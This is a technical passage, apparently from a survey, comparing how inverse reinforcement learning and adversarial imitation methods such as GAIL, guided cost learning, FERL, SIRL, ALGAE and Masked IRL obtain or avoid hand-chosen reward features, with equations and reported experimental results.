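Bayesian REX, which Brown and colleagues published in 2020, already had a similar structure. It trains a network's features on self-supervised tasks, whose correct answers come from the recordings themselves and not from human labels. It then freezes the network and learns a linear reward on top. The evidence for the weights consists of rankings: a person says which of two trajectories is better, and the method treats the probability of that answer as

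$$P(\tau_1 \text{ better than } \tau_2) = \frac{e^{-w\cdot\Phi(\tau_1)}}{e^{-w\cdot\Phi(\tau_1)} + e^{-w\cdot\Phi(\tau_2)}},$$

written here for costs, with $\Phi(\tau)$ for the feature totals along a trajectory. Since the features are frozen, the totals need computing only once. Checking a new weight vector then takes a few multiplications and no reinforcement learning, so the method can sample a great many weight vectors and report how uncertain it is about them. The price is that somebody has to rank the trajectories.

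Other methods use successor features, the expected discounted feature totals from a given state and action onwards:

$$\psi^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \gamma^t \phi(s_t,a_t) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\, a_0 = a\Big].$$

This is the feature expectation with a fixed starting point, and $w\cdot\psi^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected future cost of taking action $a$. Successor-feature matching, by Jain and colleagues, uses such totals to change the policy directly, without recovering a cost first. To see why no separate cost is necessary, take the objective $\tfrac12\|\Delta\|_2^2$, where $\Delta$ is the gap in feature expectations. For a policy with parameters $\theta$ its gradient is

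$$\nabla_\theta\, \tfrac{1}{2}\|\Delta\|_2^2 = \sum_i \Delta_i\, \nabla_\theta\, \phi_i(\pi_\theta).$$

That is the gradient of an ordinary expected cost with weights fixed at $\Delta$, so the learner can improve its policy in small steps, as in Ho and colleagues' method. Matching still covers only what the features measure, so how the network learned them matters as much as before.

*Basis for Intentions* (2022) trains the learner by reinforcement learning on many tasks in the same kind of environment before it sees any demonstrations. Its method, BASIS, learns successor features that serve all of these tasks, so the demonstrations only have to determine how the new task weights those features. In a gridworld, a highway and a roundabout, BASIS recovered the expert's reward up to 10 times more accurately than IRL methods with their own pre-training, and earned up to 15 times more true reward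 than imitation-learning baselines. However, the features depend on which training tasks the designer chooses. If none of them rewards keeping clear of cyclists, the network is unlikely to learn a feature for it.

*ConTraIRL* goes further towards transfer by learning two separate representations, one of the environment's dynamics and one of the goal. The reward for a new pairing of environment and goal can then use both. On simulated control tasks, it transferred to pairings absent from training from a few examples.

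### Missing inputs and correlated inputs

These methods can only combine the inputs they receive, so no tree, classifier, kernel or polynomial can separate two situations with identical raw inputs. Choi and Kim call it a "small assumption" that an expert supplies tests covering everything relevant. Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, consider it impossible to specify every relevant feature in advance for real-world tasks. They also object that FIRL depends on hand-made components and discrete states.

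This objection is strong against methods that start from a list of tests and weaker against those that start from rich sensor data. Nobody gave MMPBoost a road feature, but roads were visible in the photograph. The walking robots' true rewards depended on distance travelled and motor torque, but the inputs included neither, so the selected features used velocities and joint angles instead. A camera image leaves out much less than a list of 30 tests, but it also contains far more irrelevant detail, which makes it harder to tell from the demonstrations what the expert cared about.

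Adding more inputs doesn't remove that difficulty. On the GPIRL highway, every vehicle is either police or civilian and either a car or a motorcycle. Suppose that on the training road all the police ride motorcycles and nobody else does. "Near police" and "near a motorcycle" then have the same value in every state. If a driver slows down near police motorcycles, no number of demonstrations on that road can show which of the two features is the reason.

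The methods handle such a tie differently. FIRL's tree splits on one of the two inputs, chosen by chance. The F-statistic ranks them equally, so selection may keep both. GPIRL also chooses one. With identical inputs, the kernel depends only on the sum of the two relevances. If the sum is 2, putting it all on one input gives a penalty of $\log 3 \approx 1.10$, while an even split gives $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. The penalty that makes GPIRL good at ignoring distractors therefore also makes it rely on only one of the two inputs. If that input is motorcycles, the learner will speed past a police car on the next road.

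Levine and colleagues suggest collecting more demonstrations wherever a Gaussian process's estimate of the reward is uncertain. That would help with unfamiliar situations, but it might not help once the relevance of "near police" is zero. The process then cannot distinguish a police car on an otherwise ordinary stretch of road from a civilian one, so its estimate is no more uncertain there than elsewhere. Averaging over many sampled explanations, as BNP-FIRL does, is safer in principle, since some samples would explain the demonstrations by police and others by motorcycles. The averaged reward would then discourage speeding near either.

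The transfer tests address only part of this problem. In objectworld and on the highway, a random generator places the objects, so any correlation in one training environment is accidental and unlikely to recur in the next. GPIRL's good scores on new grids and roads show that it handles accidental correlations better than its rivals. But if police ride motorcycles everywhere that demonstrations are recorded, a learner that confuses the two will do just as well on held-out tests from those places, and the mistake will appear only after the car has moved somewhere else. The practical remedy is to collect demonstrations in places that differ, or to ask a person whether police or motorcycles matter.

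## The case for dropping the fixed features

If a small set of features prevents a learner from imitating the expert, the learner can search over nearly all cost functions instead. It then needs another constraint to keep the cost function from fitting chance patterns in the data.

Ho and Ermon analysed two extremes, a constant regulariser and one that allows only cost functions that are weighted sums of fixed features, and then looked for a regulariser between them.

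### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Their method, generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), admits any cost function that is negative everywhere and penalises it by

$$\psi_{GA}(c) = \sum_{s,a} \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a)\, g(c(s,a)), \qquad g(x) = -x - \log(1 - e^x).$$

The penalty $g$ is smallest at a cost of $-\ln 2 \approx -0.69$. It grows without limit as the cost approaches zero, and roughly in proportion to the cost's magnitude when the cost is very negative. Only pairs that the expert visits contribute to the sum, so the regulariser discourages high costs on those pairs and leaves all other costs free. Unlike a fixed feature list, it also changes with the demonstrations.

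The earlier formula for IRL followed by reinforcement learning needs the convex conjugate of this regulariser. Two terms cancel, which leaves

$$\psi_{GA}^*(\rho_\pi - \rho_{\pi_E}) = \sum_{s,a} \max_{c<0} \big[\rho_\pi(s,a)\, c + \rho_{\pi_E}(s,a) \log(1 - e^{c})\big].$$

Now write $c = \log D$, where $D$ lies between 0 and 1. Each term becomes $\rho_\pi \log D + \rho_{\pi_E} \log(1-D)$, which is the standard objective for training a classifier to tell two sets of examples apart. Here $D(s,a)$ is the classifier's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the learner and not the expert. This classifier is the discriminator, and its best possible output is $\rho_\pi / (\rho_\pi + \rho_{\pi_E})$. Substituting that value gives, up to a constant, the Jensen–Shannon divergence: the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences of the two distributions from their average. It is zero only when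 the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures are equal, so a learner that reaches zero has copied the expert's policy. The full problem, with an optional entropy bonus of strength $\lambda$, is

$$\min_\pi \Big[ -\lambda H(\pi) + \max_D \sum_{s,a} \big( \rho_\pi \log D + \rho_{\pi_E} \log(1 - D) \big) \Big],$$

where $\rho_\pi$, $\rho_{\pi_E}$ and $D$ all depend on $(s,a)$.

In the earlier route example, the driver split trips between routes A (past the school), B and C in the proportions 0%, 90% and 10%, while the learner that matched only length split them 45%, 45% and 10%. The best discriminator assigns A, B and C values of 1, 1/3 and 1/2, and the costs are the logarithms of these values, which are 0, $-1.10$ and $-0.69$. Route A now has the highest cost, although nobody wrote a feature for the school. The discriminator still needs an input that differs between A and B, such as the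 street name. If its only input is length, A and B get the same cost, as before.

The algorithm repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator's parameters, raising $D$ on the learner's pairs and lowering it on the expert's.
3. Treat $\log D(s,a)$ as the cost, and change the policy slightly to reduce its expected total. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits how far the action probabilities can move in one step, so that a noisy estimate does little damage.

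Ho and colleagues' method for the linear and convex classes alternates in the same way, but computes the cost in step 2 with an exact formula. GAIL replaces the formula with a neural network, which had two hidden layers of 100 units in Ho and Ermon's tests.

The regulariser does not prevent overfitting by itself. In a continuous environment, the learner almost never repeats one of the expert's recorded pairs exactly. A discriminator that could take any value at any point would therefore output 1 on everything the learner does, and the resulting cost of zero would not show the learner how to improve. GAIL works because a network trained in small steps gives similar outputs to similar pairs. GAIL has dropped the feature list, but its architecture and training procedure still restrict the cost. *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) describes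 a trade-off in choosing the reward class, which must be rich enough to recover the expert's policy but limited enough to generalise from a finite sample.

### Neural costs with maximum entropy

A year before GAIL, Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, kept the maximum-entropy model and replaced only its weighted sum, using a network $r_\theta$ that computes the reward of each state. By the chain rule, the gradient of the demonstrations' log probability is

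$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \theta} = \sum_s \big(\mu_E(s) - \mu_\theta(s)\big)\, \frac{\partial r_\theta(s)}{\partial \theta},$$

where $\mu_E(s)$ counts the expert's visits to state $s$ and $\mu_\theta(s)$ the visits that the model expects. Wherever the expert goes more often than the model, the reward should rise. Backpropagation, the usual way of training networks, turns this error at each state into changes to the parameters. If the reward is a weighted sum, its derivative is simply the feature vector, and the formula reduces to the difference in feature totals that Ziebart and colleagues used. Their method is the special case of a network with one layer.

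To test this, Wulfmeier and colleagues coloured every cell of a grid red or blue at random. A cell's reward was positive if exactly four of the nine cells in its 3-by-3 neighbourhood were blue, negative if exactly five were, and zero otherwise. The inputs were the nine colours. One cell's colour is a poor predictor of the reward, and a weighted sum of the nine colours cannot rise at four blue cells and then fall at five. The network recovered the reward accurately from 128 demonstrations, in which 30% of the actions were random. GPIRL, the Gaussian-process method from the previous section, gave wrong rewards for patterns missing from its training data, because its kernel gives similar patterns similar rewards. BNP-FIRL also did poorly, and they calculate that it would need 512 conjunctions, one for every pattern. The reward would be linear in two features, one for exactly four blue cells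 and one for exactly five, so the test shows how a network performs when nobody has thought to count the blue cells.

On objectworld, the network needed more demonstrations than GPIRL to reach the same accuracy, and still more when it received a raw map of the objects and had to learn the distances. Wulfmeier and colleagues expect this to stop mattering once robots gather data automatically. That is plausible for cars that record their human drivers, but for most robots somebody still has to perform each demonstration.

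Their method also solves the whole decision problem at every gradient step, which requires a known environment and a manageable number of states. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, removed both requirements so that they could train a real robot arm. The hard part of the maximum-entropy model is its normalising constant, which sums over every possible trajectory. They estimate it from $M$ trajectories that the robot has tried, so with $N$ demonstrations the quantity to minimise is

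$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \frac{e^{-c_\theta(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

The first term lowers the cost of the demonstrations $\tau_i$. The second raises the cost of the robot's own trajectories $\tau_j$, mostly those whose current cost is low. Dividing by their probability $q$ corrects for how often the robot tries them. The estimate is poor if the robot never tries a low-cost trajectory. Finn and colleagues therefore improve the controller a little under the current cost, collect new trajectories, update the cost and repeat. The controller guides the sampling, which gives the method its name.

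In their simulated tasks, the cost had between about 3,000 and 16,000 parameters, and there were only 20 to 32 demonstrations to fit them. Penalising large parameters was often not enough, so Finn and colleagues added two regularisers. Writing $c_t$ for the cost at time $t$ along a trajectory, these are

$$\sum_t \big[(c_{t+1} - c_t) - (c_t - c_{t-1})\big]^2 \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_t \big[\max(0,\; c_t - c_{t-1} - 1)\big]^2 .$$

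The first regulariser favours costs that change at a steady rate. Costs of 5, 4 and 3 at successive steps receive no penalty, while costs of 5, 4 and 5 receive a penalty of 4. The second is applied to demonstrations and is meant to make the cost fall steadily as the expert nears the goal, although its formula penalises only rises of more than 1 per step. In simulation, the robot failed to insert a peg into a hole without the first regulariser. The second helped in three of four settings.

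Like features, these regularisers contain knowledge about the task. The assumption that cost falls over time suits putting a plate in a rack, which ends when the plate is in place, but not keeping to a lane, which has no goal to reach. Still, a designer can reuse the assumption for many tasks that have a goal, whereas a feature is usually specific to one task.

The robot, a PR2, learned each task from 20 to 30 demonstrations that people gave by moving its arm. It placed a plate in the correct slot of a dish rack on every test. An earlier sampling method with the same kind of network never succeeded, and a cost that the researchers wrote by hand produced movements so rough that a plate cracked. In a second task, the robot poured almonds from one cup into another and got 84.7% of them in, compared with 10% for the earlier method. With a simpler cost, quadratic in the inputs, none went in. As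 Finn and colleagues note, a quadratic cost is a weighted sum of squares and products, so a linear cost failed here with the same kinds of features as Baimukashev and colleagues' polynomials. However, this was only one task, and the network's learning was made easier by an autoencoder, a separately trained network that compressed the camera images it used as visual inputs. Attempts to learn the cost directly from pixels failed.

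### Infinitely many features

A designer can also keep the linear class and make the list of features infinite. A kernel $k(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two state-action pairs, and for a suitable kernel it equals the inner product $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$ of two feature vectors that may be infinitely long. Nobody has to write these vectors down. With weight vectors of length at most one, the worst excess cost is again $\|\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi_E)\|$, by the same argument as for a short list. Multiplying out the square gives

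$$\|\phi(\pi) - \phi(\pi_E)\|^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)],$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the learner's pairs and $y$ and $y'$ from the expert's. This distance is the maximum mean discrepancy. Kim and Park (2018), in *Imitation Learning via Kernel Mean Embedding*, used it to turn a classical apprenticeship algorithm into a way of matching the expert's whole distribution of states and actions. The worst-case cost has a formula, high near the learner's pairs and low near the expert's, so there is no discriminator to train. They present the method as much simpler than adversarial training and as robust when demonstrations are scarce.

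The kernel detects the mismatch that average speed missed earlier, between a driver who holds a steady 25 metres per second and a learner that alternates between 20 and 30. Let $k(v,v') = e^{-(v-v')^2/2h^2}$ with a width $h$ of 5. The discrepancy is then 0.60, on a scale from 0 to 1.41, without anyone adding $v^2$ as a feature. But someone has to choose $h$. At a width of 50, the discrepancy falls to 0.009, which sampling noise would hide. At a width of 0.5, a learner at a steady 22 and one at a steady 30 both have a discrepancy of 1.41, so slowing down a little from 30 barely lowers it. *Variational Adversarial Kernel Learned Imitation Learning*, by Yang, Vereshchaka and colleagues, addresses the problem of uninformative distances by learning the kernel during training.

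An infinite list of features still requires the assumption that the true cost is in the class. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) studies very large populations whose members each respond to the crowd. It replaces a finite feature list with a kernel but still assumes that the expert's reward belongs to the kernel's space of functions, just as the linear version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the listed features.

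The choice of class also determines which distance between occupancy measures the learner minimises. *Wasserstein Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2019) sets out the last three rows of this table:

| Costs allowed | Distance minimised |
|---|---|
| Weighted sums of listed features, weights of length at most 1 | Euclidean distance between feature expectations |
| Any negative cost, with GAIL's penalty | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
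| Any cost between −1 and 1 | Total variation, which adds up the differences pair by pair |
| Kernel functions of length at most 1 | Maximum mean discrepancy |
| Costs that change no faster than the distance between pairs | Wasserstein distance, the least effort of moving one distribution onto the other |

Neural costs are closer to the first row than they look. The last layer of a typical network computes $w\cdot\phi_\theta(s,a)$, a weighted sum of the outputs of the layers below, and GAIL's discriminator passes such a sum through a fixed function to get a probability. If training stops changing $\theta$, the costs form a linear class with learned features. While $\theta$ is changing, the learner chooses its features and their weights together. The fit is then no longer convex, so two runs on the same demonstrations can end with different costs.

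### Unstable training

Critics of adversarial imitation often begin with its instability. The policy and the discriminator keep changing in response to each other, so neither has a fixed target. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, describes a common failure in which the discriminator becomes overconfident early in training and gives some poor transitions near-perfect scores, which causes spikes in the reward.

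In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten simulated tasks while varying over 50 design choices. On the four easiest tasks, the learners did very well with no explicit regularisation of the discriminator. Regularisation mattered on harder tasks, and the best method overall was spectral normalisation, which limits how sharply the discriminator's output can change with its input. Dropout and weight decay were nearly as good. Without such regularisation inside the network, the discriminator worked best when it learned at least 100 times more slowly than the policy. These results suggest that instability is manageable, but that managing it requires tuning a new set of choices, sometimes separately for each task.

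GAIL requires its cost to be negative everywhere. If all episodes last equally long, this is harmless, because adding a constant to the cost does not change which policy is best. But in some simulated robot tasks, the episode ends when the robot falls over. Every extra step then reduces the total cost, so a policy can lower its cost by keeping the robot upright, even without imitating the expert. On such tasks, Orsini and colleagues found that the always-negative cost did much better than the alternatives, and that its advantage disappeared once the discriminator could also score the state after an episode ends. Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on several of the same robots, so some of its early success may have come from this bias toward longer episodes.

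Compared with demonstrations generated by trained programs, human demonstrations also worked best with more regularisation, smaller discriminators and a different formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. Orsini and colleagues had human data for only two tasks, but most of the field's evidence comes from trained programs.

Recent work has moved from the discriminator to other parts of the method. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) searches automatically for a better formula for turning the discriminator's output into a reward. *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (2025) drops adversarial training and updates the reward in steps designed for stability. The older fixes are still in use. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which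 uses expert examples to train language models to reason, updates the discriminator several times for each policy update, trains it on stored examples as well as new ones, and clips its rewards.

### Practice in the environment

GAIL needs few demonstrations but a lot of interaction with the environment. Ho and Ermon's simulated walkers took 25 million simulation steps each, and the humanoid took 75 million, about as many as TRPO needs when it knows the true cost. At the PR2's rate of 20 commands a second, 25 million steps would take two weeks of continuous operation. Guided cost learning used 90 five-second trials for the dish rack, or seven and a half minutes. It needs so few because it fits simple local models of how the arm moves, which suit a short arm movement better than a long walk.

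Sen and Bhatnagar (2025), in *Enabling Off-Policy Imitation Learning with Deep Actor-Critic Stabilization*, trace the problem to on-policy algorithms such as TRPO, which learn only from the current policy's trajectories. Orsini and colleagues found that all three off-policy algorithms they tried, which reuse old trajectories, needed far fewer steps than the nearly on-policy one.

Ho and Ermon had suggested reducing practice in a different way, by starting with a policy from behavioural cloning, which requires none. When Orsini and colleagues tried this, the overall gain was very small. The cloned policy usually got worse at once because the discriminator and the network that predicts future rewards still had random parameters. In *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) reach a matching theoretical conclusion, that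 with a pretrained policy most of the remaining error comes from the reward. They therefore pretrain both the policy and the reward, and prove a better bound on the gap between learner and expert.

### Irrelevant cues

A flexible discriminator can use any difference between the expert's data and the learner's, including ones unrelated to the task. I think this is the most serious objection, because it follows from the method's main advantage.

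Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) demonstrated the problem in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*. They used camera images and 100 human demonstrations to train a simulated arm to lift a red block. A version of GAIL learned this well, but when they added a blue and a green block that played no part in the task, its best score fell from about 165 to about 30 out of 200. The discriminator had memorised the blocks' starting positions in the 100 demonstrations, so it could identify the expert perfectly without using the arm's movements. Performance recovered considerably when they started the learner's training episodes from those same positions.

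The problem gets worse as the learner improves. At first, clumsy movement distinguishes the learner from the expert. Once the learner moves well, only irrelevant differences are left, and training pushes the discriminator to rely on them. General regularisation helps little, because the discriminator needs information about where the blocks are to determine whether the arm has lifted the right one. Spectral normalisation brought only a slight improvement.

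Żołna and colleagues address this by training the discriminator *not* to distinguish between some expert and learner images that differ only in irrelevant ways. This specifies what the discriminator should ignore, instead of listing the features that matter. They used the first ten frames of each episode, before either the expert or the learner had done anything useful. With the extra blocks present, this raised the best score to about 180. The method doesn't need a list of irrelevant cues, but someone has to know that early frames contain no useful behaviour, and it can't remove a cue that appears only later.

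Fixed features also helped here. One comparison used a discriminator made of a tiny network on top of a larger one with random, frozen parameters. Combined with early stopping of successful episodes, this setup beat behavioural cloning on the task with extra blocks, which the fully trained discriminator did not. It still did clearly worse than the remedy above, but the result shows that restricting the cost class can help a learner by hiding irrelevant detail, even though it can also hide relevant detail.

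### Reading the cost, and choosing its inputs

A designer can show a taxi driver a list of weights, but not a network's parameters. The cost that GAIL learns may also contain little to interpret. When the learner matches the expert perfectly, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere, so every action has the same cost. *Lipschitzness Is All You Need To Tame Off-policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) accordingly describes the discriminator as a measure of similarity between learner and expert that stands in for a reward, not as an estimate of the expert's own reward.

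People can still probe a discriminator. Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026), in *KlaskTron-IL*, trained GAIL to play Klask, a table game in which each player moves a peg to knock a ball into the other's goal. They varied the distance between peg and ball while holding everything else fixed, and the discriminator's score for expert-like play fell steadily as the distance grew. They suggest that such probing could replace hand-tuning of reward terms. But the score moved only between 0.50 and 0.52, and the learner played passively near the centre. The learner also moved at its maximum allowed speed, five times the expert's limit, on 99.65% of steps, so the discriminator may have told learner from expert by speed alone. Probing also doesn't produce a list of the features that matter, because someone has to suspect a feature, as the experimenters did with peg-to-ball distance, before they can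 test it.

Even without a feature list, the designer still has to choose the inputs. Bhattacharyya and colleagues chose GAIL for their model of highway driving because human drivers' costs may be too complex for a small class of cost functions to represent. The driving policy still received hand-chosen measurements, including the distance to the car ahead, the position in the lane, readings from 20 simulated laser beams, and indicators for collisions and leaving the lane. They also found it difficult to build knowledge of driving into GAIL. One of their extensions, reward augmented imitation learning, adds some of that knowledge by modifying the learned reward.

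## The case for taking features from human teaching and language models

Several research groups argue that demonstrations are good evidence of how much each feature matters, because every path trades some features off against others, but poor evidence of which features matter, because many features can explain the same path. If a person guides a robot arm in a curve around a laptop, the reason could be the laptop, a wish to keep the arm near somebody at the table, or a liking for curves. Asking can resolve this kind of ambiguity. A driver who slows down near police motorcycles could say in one sentence whether the police or the motorcycles are the reason, while no number of demonstrations on the same road could settle it. The groups therefore ask people for the features separately, through gestures, comparisons or typed remarks, and mostly use the demonstrations to set the weights.

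### Choosing which feature to teach

Haug and colleagues introduced teaching risk, which measures how much of the true reward a learner's features miss, and worked out how a teacher could reduce it by adding features one at a time. For a car, adding a feature might mean installing a sensor. If the teacher could add any feature, the best choice would be the true reward itself, which would reduce the risk to zero. Haug and colleagues rule this out by limiting the teacher to a fixed set of teachable features, since sensors cost money. Their algorithm, TRGREEDY, adds whichever teachable feature lowers the risk most, lets the learner imitate the teacher again, and repeats.

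In the five-cell corridor from earlier, where the learner measures only visits to the centre, TRGREEDY would add one of the two end cells, because they have the largest weights. Either one is enough to identify the expert's policy.

Haug and colleagues ran 100 tests, without human participants, on random grids with 70 teachable features each. TRGREEDY did much better than adding features at random. It did slightly worse than a method that simulated the learner's whole training for every remaining feature, but that method took far longer and required the teacher to know how the learner learns. TRGREEDY still requires the teacher to know the true weights, and a person who can write those down has little need for demonstrations. The algorithm is more useful for explaining which feature is worth teaching first than as a procedure for a person teaching a robot.

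### Showing a robot how a feature varies

Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, designed a way for people to teach a feature without writing it down. They call the new kind of input a feature trace. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person puts the robot's hand directly above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The trace doesn't show how to carry coffee. It shows only one quantity going from high to low. Their method, FERL, has four steps:

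1. The robot carries out its task using a cost built from the features it has, and the person pushes the arm to correct it.
2. If a confidence estimate shows that those features explain the push badly, the program requests several traces.
3. A small neural network learns a new feature $\phi_{\text{new}}(s)$, between 0 and 1, that falls along every trace.
4. The new feature joins the list with a weight of zero, and the original push then sets its weight.

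In step 3, the probability that state $s$ ranks above state $s'$ is

$$P(s \succ s') = \frac{e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s)}}{e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s)} + e^{\phi_{\text{new}}(s')}},$$

and training makes the order of states in each trace probable. It also treats the starting states of different traces as tied, and does the same for their end states, so that all the traces share one scale. The traces in their robot experiments had 39 states on average. A trace of that length contains 741 ordered pairs, so ten of them supply 7,410 pairs and 90 ties. The pairs overlap heavily, but a demonstration of similar length provides only the information that its total cost is low.

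Step 4 compares the robot's planned path $\tau$ with the path $\tau_H$ that results from the push:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha\,\big[\Phi(\tau_H) - \Phi(\tau)\big],$$

where $\Phi$ gives the feature totals along a path and $\alpha$ is a step size. If the push cuts total closeness to the laptop from 6 to 2 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the weight on closeness rises from 0 to 0.4. The cost remains a weighted sum, and the neural network is confined to the one feature that was missing.

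An expert user first taught six features to a real robot arm with seven joints. Most of the learned features were close to the intended functions, but one that penalised passing between two objects matched only the general shape. Training on the arm's positions and orientations together was surprisingly hard because the two are correlated, so Bobu and colleagues gave the network only one or the other. This meant that someone who already knew what kind of feature was missing still had to choose the inputs.

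On all three tasks, and with every amount of data tested, FERL came closer to the true reward than a version of maximum-entropy IRL that used a neural network and learned from demonstrations. Both methods started with two known features. The test suited FERL because the true reward was a weighted sum of those two features and the one FERL was learning.

Twelve people with technical backgrounds also tried the method, using a simulator because the pandemic ruled out the real arm. After practising on one feature, they taught distance from the table, closeness to the laptop and closeness to a person, with ten traces for each. Their features had errors much nearer to those of expert-taught features than to those of an untrained network. Rewards built on these features were also more accurate than those IRL learned from expert demonstrations on the physical robot. But the experimenters told participants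 which features to teach. The study therefore shows that people can demonstrate a feature described to them, but leaves open whether they could work out for themselves which feature to teach after noticing only that the robot was doing something annoying.

A person can also use traces before the robot has learned any reward. In their longer 2022 paper, Bobu and colleagues had a person teach each feature separately before demonstrating the whole task.

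### Asking which movements are alike

To give a trace, a person must know what feature is missing and be able to act it out. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) requires only that a person watch three robot movements and pick the two that are most alike. Someone who cares about keeping the cup low and far from the laptop will pair two movements that both do this, even if their paths are very different.

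A network $\phi$ turns each movement into a short list of numbers. Write $d$ for the squared distance between two such lists, $P_1$ and $P_2$ for the chosen pair, and $N$ for the odd one out. Each answer contributes the loss

$$\max\big(d(P_1,P_2) - d(P_1,N) + \alpha,\; 0\big),$$

plus the same expression with $P_1$ and $P_2$ swapped. The loss disappears once the odd one out is farther away than the partner by a margin $\alpha$. With a margin of 1, distances of 1 to the partner and 3 to the odd one out give a loss of 0, while distances of 2 and 2.5 give 0.5.

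The learner then freezes this network and fits a reward for each person from their answers about which of two movements is better. That reward is another network, not a weighted sum. Its inputs also have no names, so nobody can read through them and see what's missing.

In simulations where a program answered the questions using four known features, 1,000 answers were enough for SIRL to outperform every method it was compared with. With 100 answers, it had no advantage on a robot arm, where a single movement consists of 2,037 numbers.

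The user study had ten participants, most with technical backgrounds, and only two features, distance from the table and distance from the laptop. Each person answered 100 similarity questions, and Bobu and colleagues pooled the answers to train one network. They then assigned each person a preference, such as staying high above the table because there was smoke in the kitchen, and asked 100 questions about which of two movements suited it better. The trained network was twice as good at predicting the two features as a network with random parameters, and it led to more accurate rewards. This held even for a person whose similarity answers they had left out of training. However, the effect was much smaller than in simulation.

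Answers to similarity questions can depend on people's preferences. Suppose movement A passes close to both the table and the laptop, B close to the table only, and C close to the laptop only. B and C differ on both features, so the most similar pair must include A, and whether B or C joins it depends on whether the table or the laptop matters more. Some participants struggled to trade off the two features. Bobu and colleagues also concede that they had almost "engineered" how participants thought about the task by explaining the features beforehand.

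### Asking a language model for the missing feature

Few people will want to answer 100 questions before a robot brings them coffee. Language models offer a shortcut, because they learn from text that is full of information about what people usually care about. Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations*, used one in a loop called ALGAE:

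1. Fit the weights of the current features by maximum-entropy IRL, and plan the best trajectory under them.
2. Give the language model the demonstration, the planned trajectory and a description of the scene. Ask for the one feature that best explains the difference.
3. Have the model write code that computes this feature, and add it to the list.
4. Fit the weights again. Stop if the new trajectory is close enough to the demonstration, and otherwise return to step 2.

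MMPBoost also built features from the difference between the expert's path and the planner's. But its classifier could use any difference, including irrelevant ones, whereas a language model tends to suggest features that make sense for the task.

Peng and colleagues scored each method from 0 for the worst possible trajectory to 1 for the best. ALGAE scored 1.00 on three small gridworlds after the important object had moved. The same test with a simulated robot arm carrying a cup was harder:

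| Method | Avoid laptop | Stay near table | Keep cup upright | Avoid person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Model lists all features at once, IRL fits weights | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Model supplies features and weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Reward learned from the raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random trajectory | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

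Learning from the raw state was hardly better than chance. ALGAE had a large lead on the laptop task but none on avoiding the person. When the language model listed features without being given a failed trajectory, it tended to include many irrelevant ones. This problem was worse in a cluttered room with a real Spot, a four-legged robot with an arm. There, its features included the robot's position relative to every object in sight.

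The experiments made ALGAE's task easier. Its stopping test in step 4 compared trajectories on the true features, which no real robot would have, so a person would have to judge when to stop. The prompt for the robot arm also listed only the person, the laptop and the tabletop, and mentioned that the cup might slip, so the language model had few candidate features to choose from.

### Masking what doesn't matter

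Sometimes the learner has every input it needs and the irrelevant ones cause the trouble, as the extra coloured blocks did for GAIL. Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues (2025), in *Masked IRL*, used a language model to mark the inputs that a learner should ignore. Their reward is a neural network $r_\theta(s, \ell)$ that receives the state $s$ and an instruction $\ell$, such as "Stay away from the laptop". The state consists of 19 numbers. For this instruction, a correct mask $m$ has a 1 for the positions of the robot's hand and the laptop, and a 0 for everything else. Training adds a penalty to the usual maximum-entropy objective:

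$$\sum_s \;\sum_{j\,:\,m_j = 0} \big| r_\theta(s, \ell) - r_\theta(\tilde s_j, \ell) \big|,$$

where $\tilde s_j$ is the state with random noise added to input $j$, and the inner sum covers only the inputs that the mask marks with a 0. If the height of the table is irrelevant but changing it moves the reward from 2.0 to 2.3, the penalty for that state is 0.3. The network gradually learns to ignore the masked inputs, but it can still use one if the demonstrations strongly favour it. Hwang and colleagues also tried deleting the masked inputs outright. This did poorly with the language model's masks, because a single mistake removes a necessary input for good.

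People often give incomplete instructions, like "Stay away". For these, the language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and proposes a full instruction. It included the right one 76.4% of the time, in a test with six simple preferences. The masks then had these accuracies:

| Instruction | Share of marked inputs that mattered | Share of inputs that mattered and were marked |
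|---|---|---|
| Clear | 78.9% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 53.1% | 91.0% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified | 70.5% | 88.2% |

Clarification removed many irrelevant inputs but slightly increased the share of relevant inputs that the model missed. Missing a relevant input is the more harmful mistake, because training then pushes the reward to ignore something that matters.

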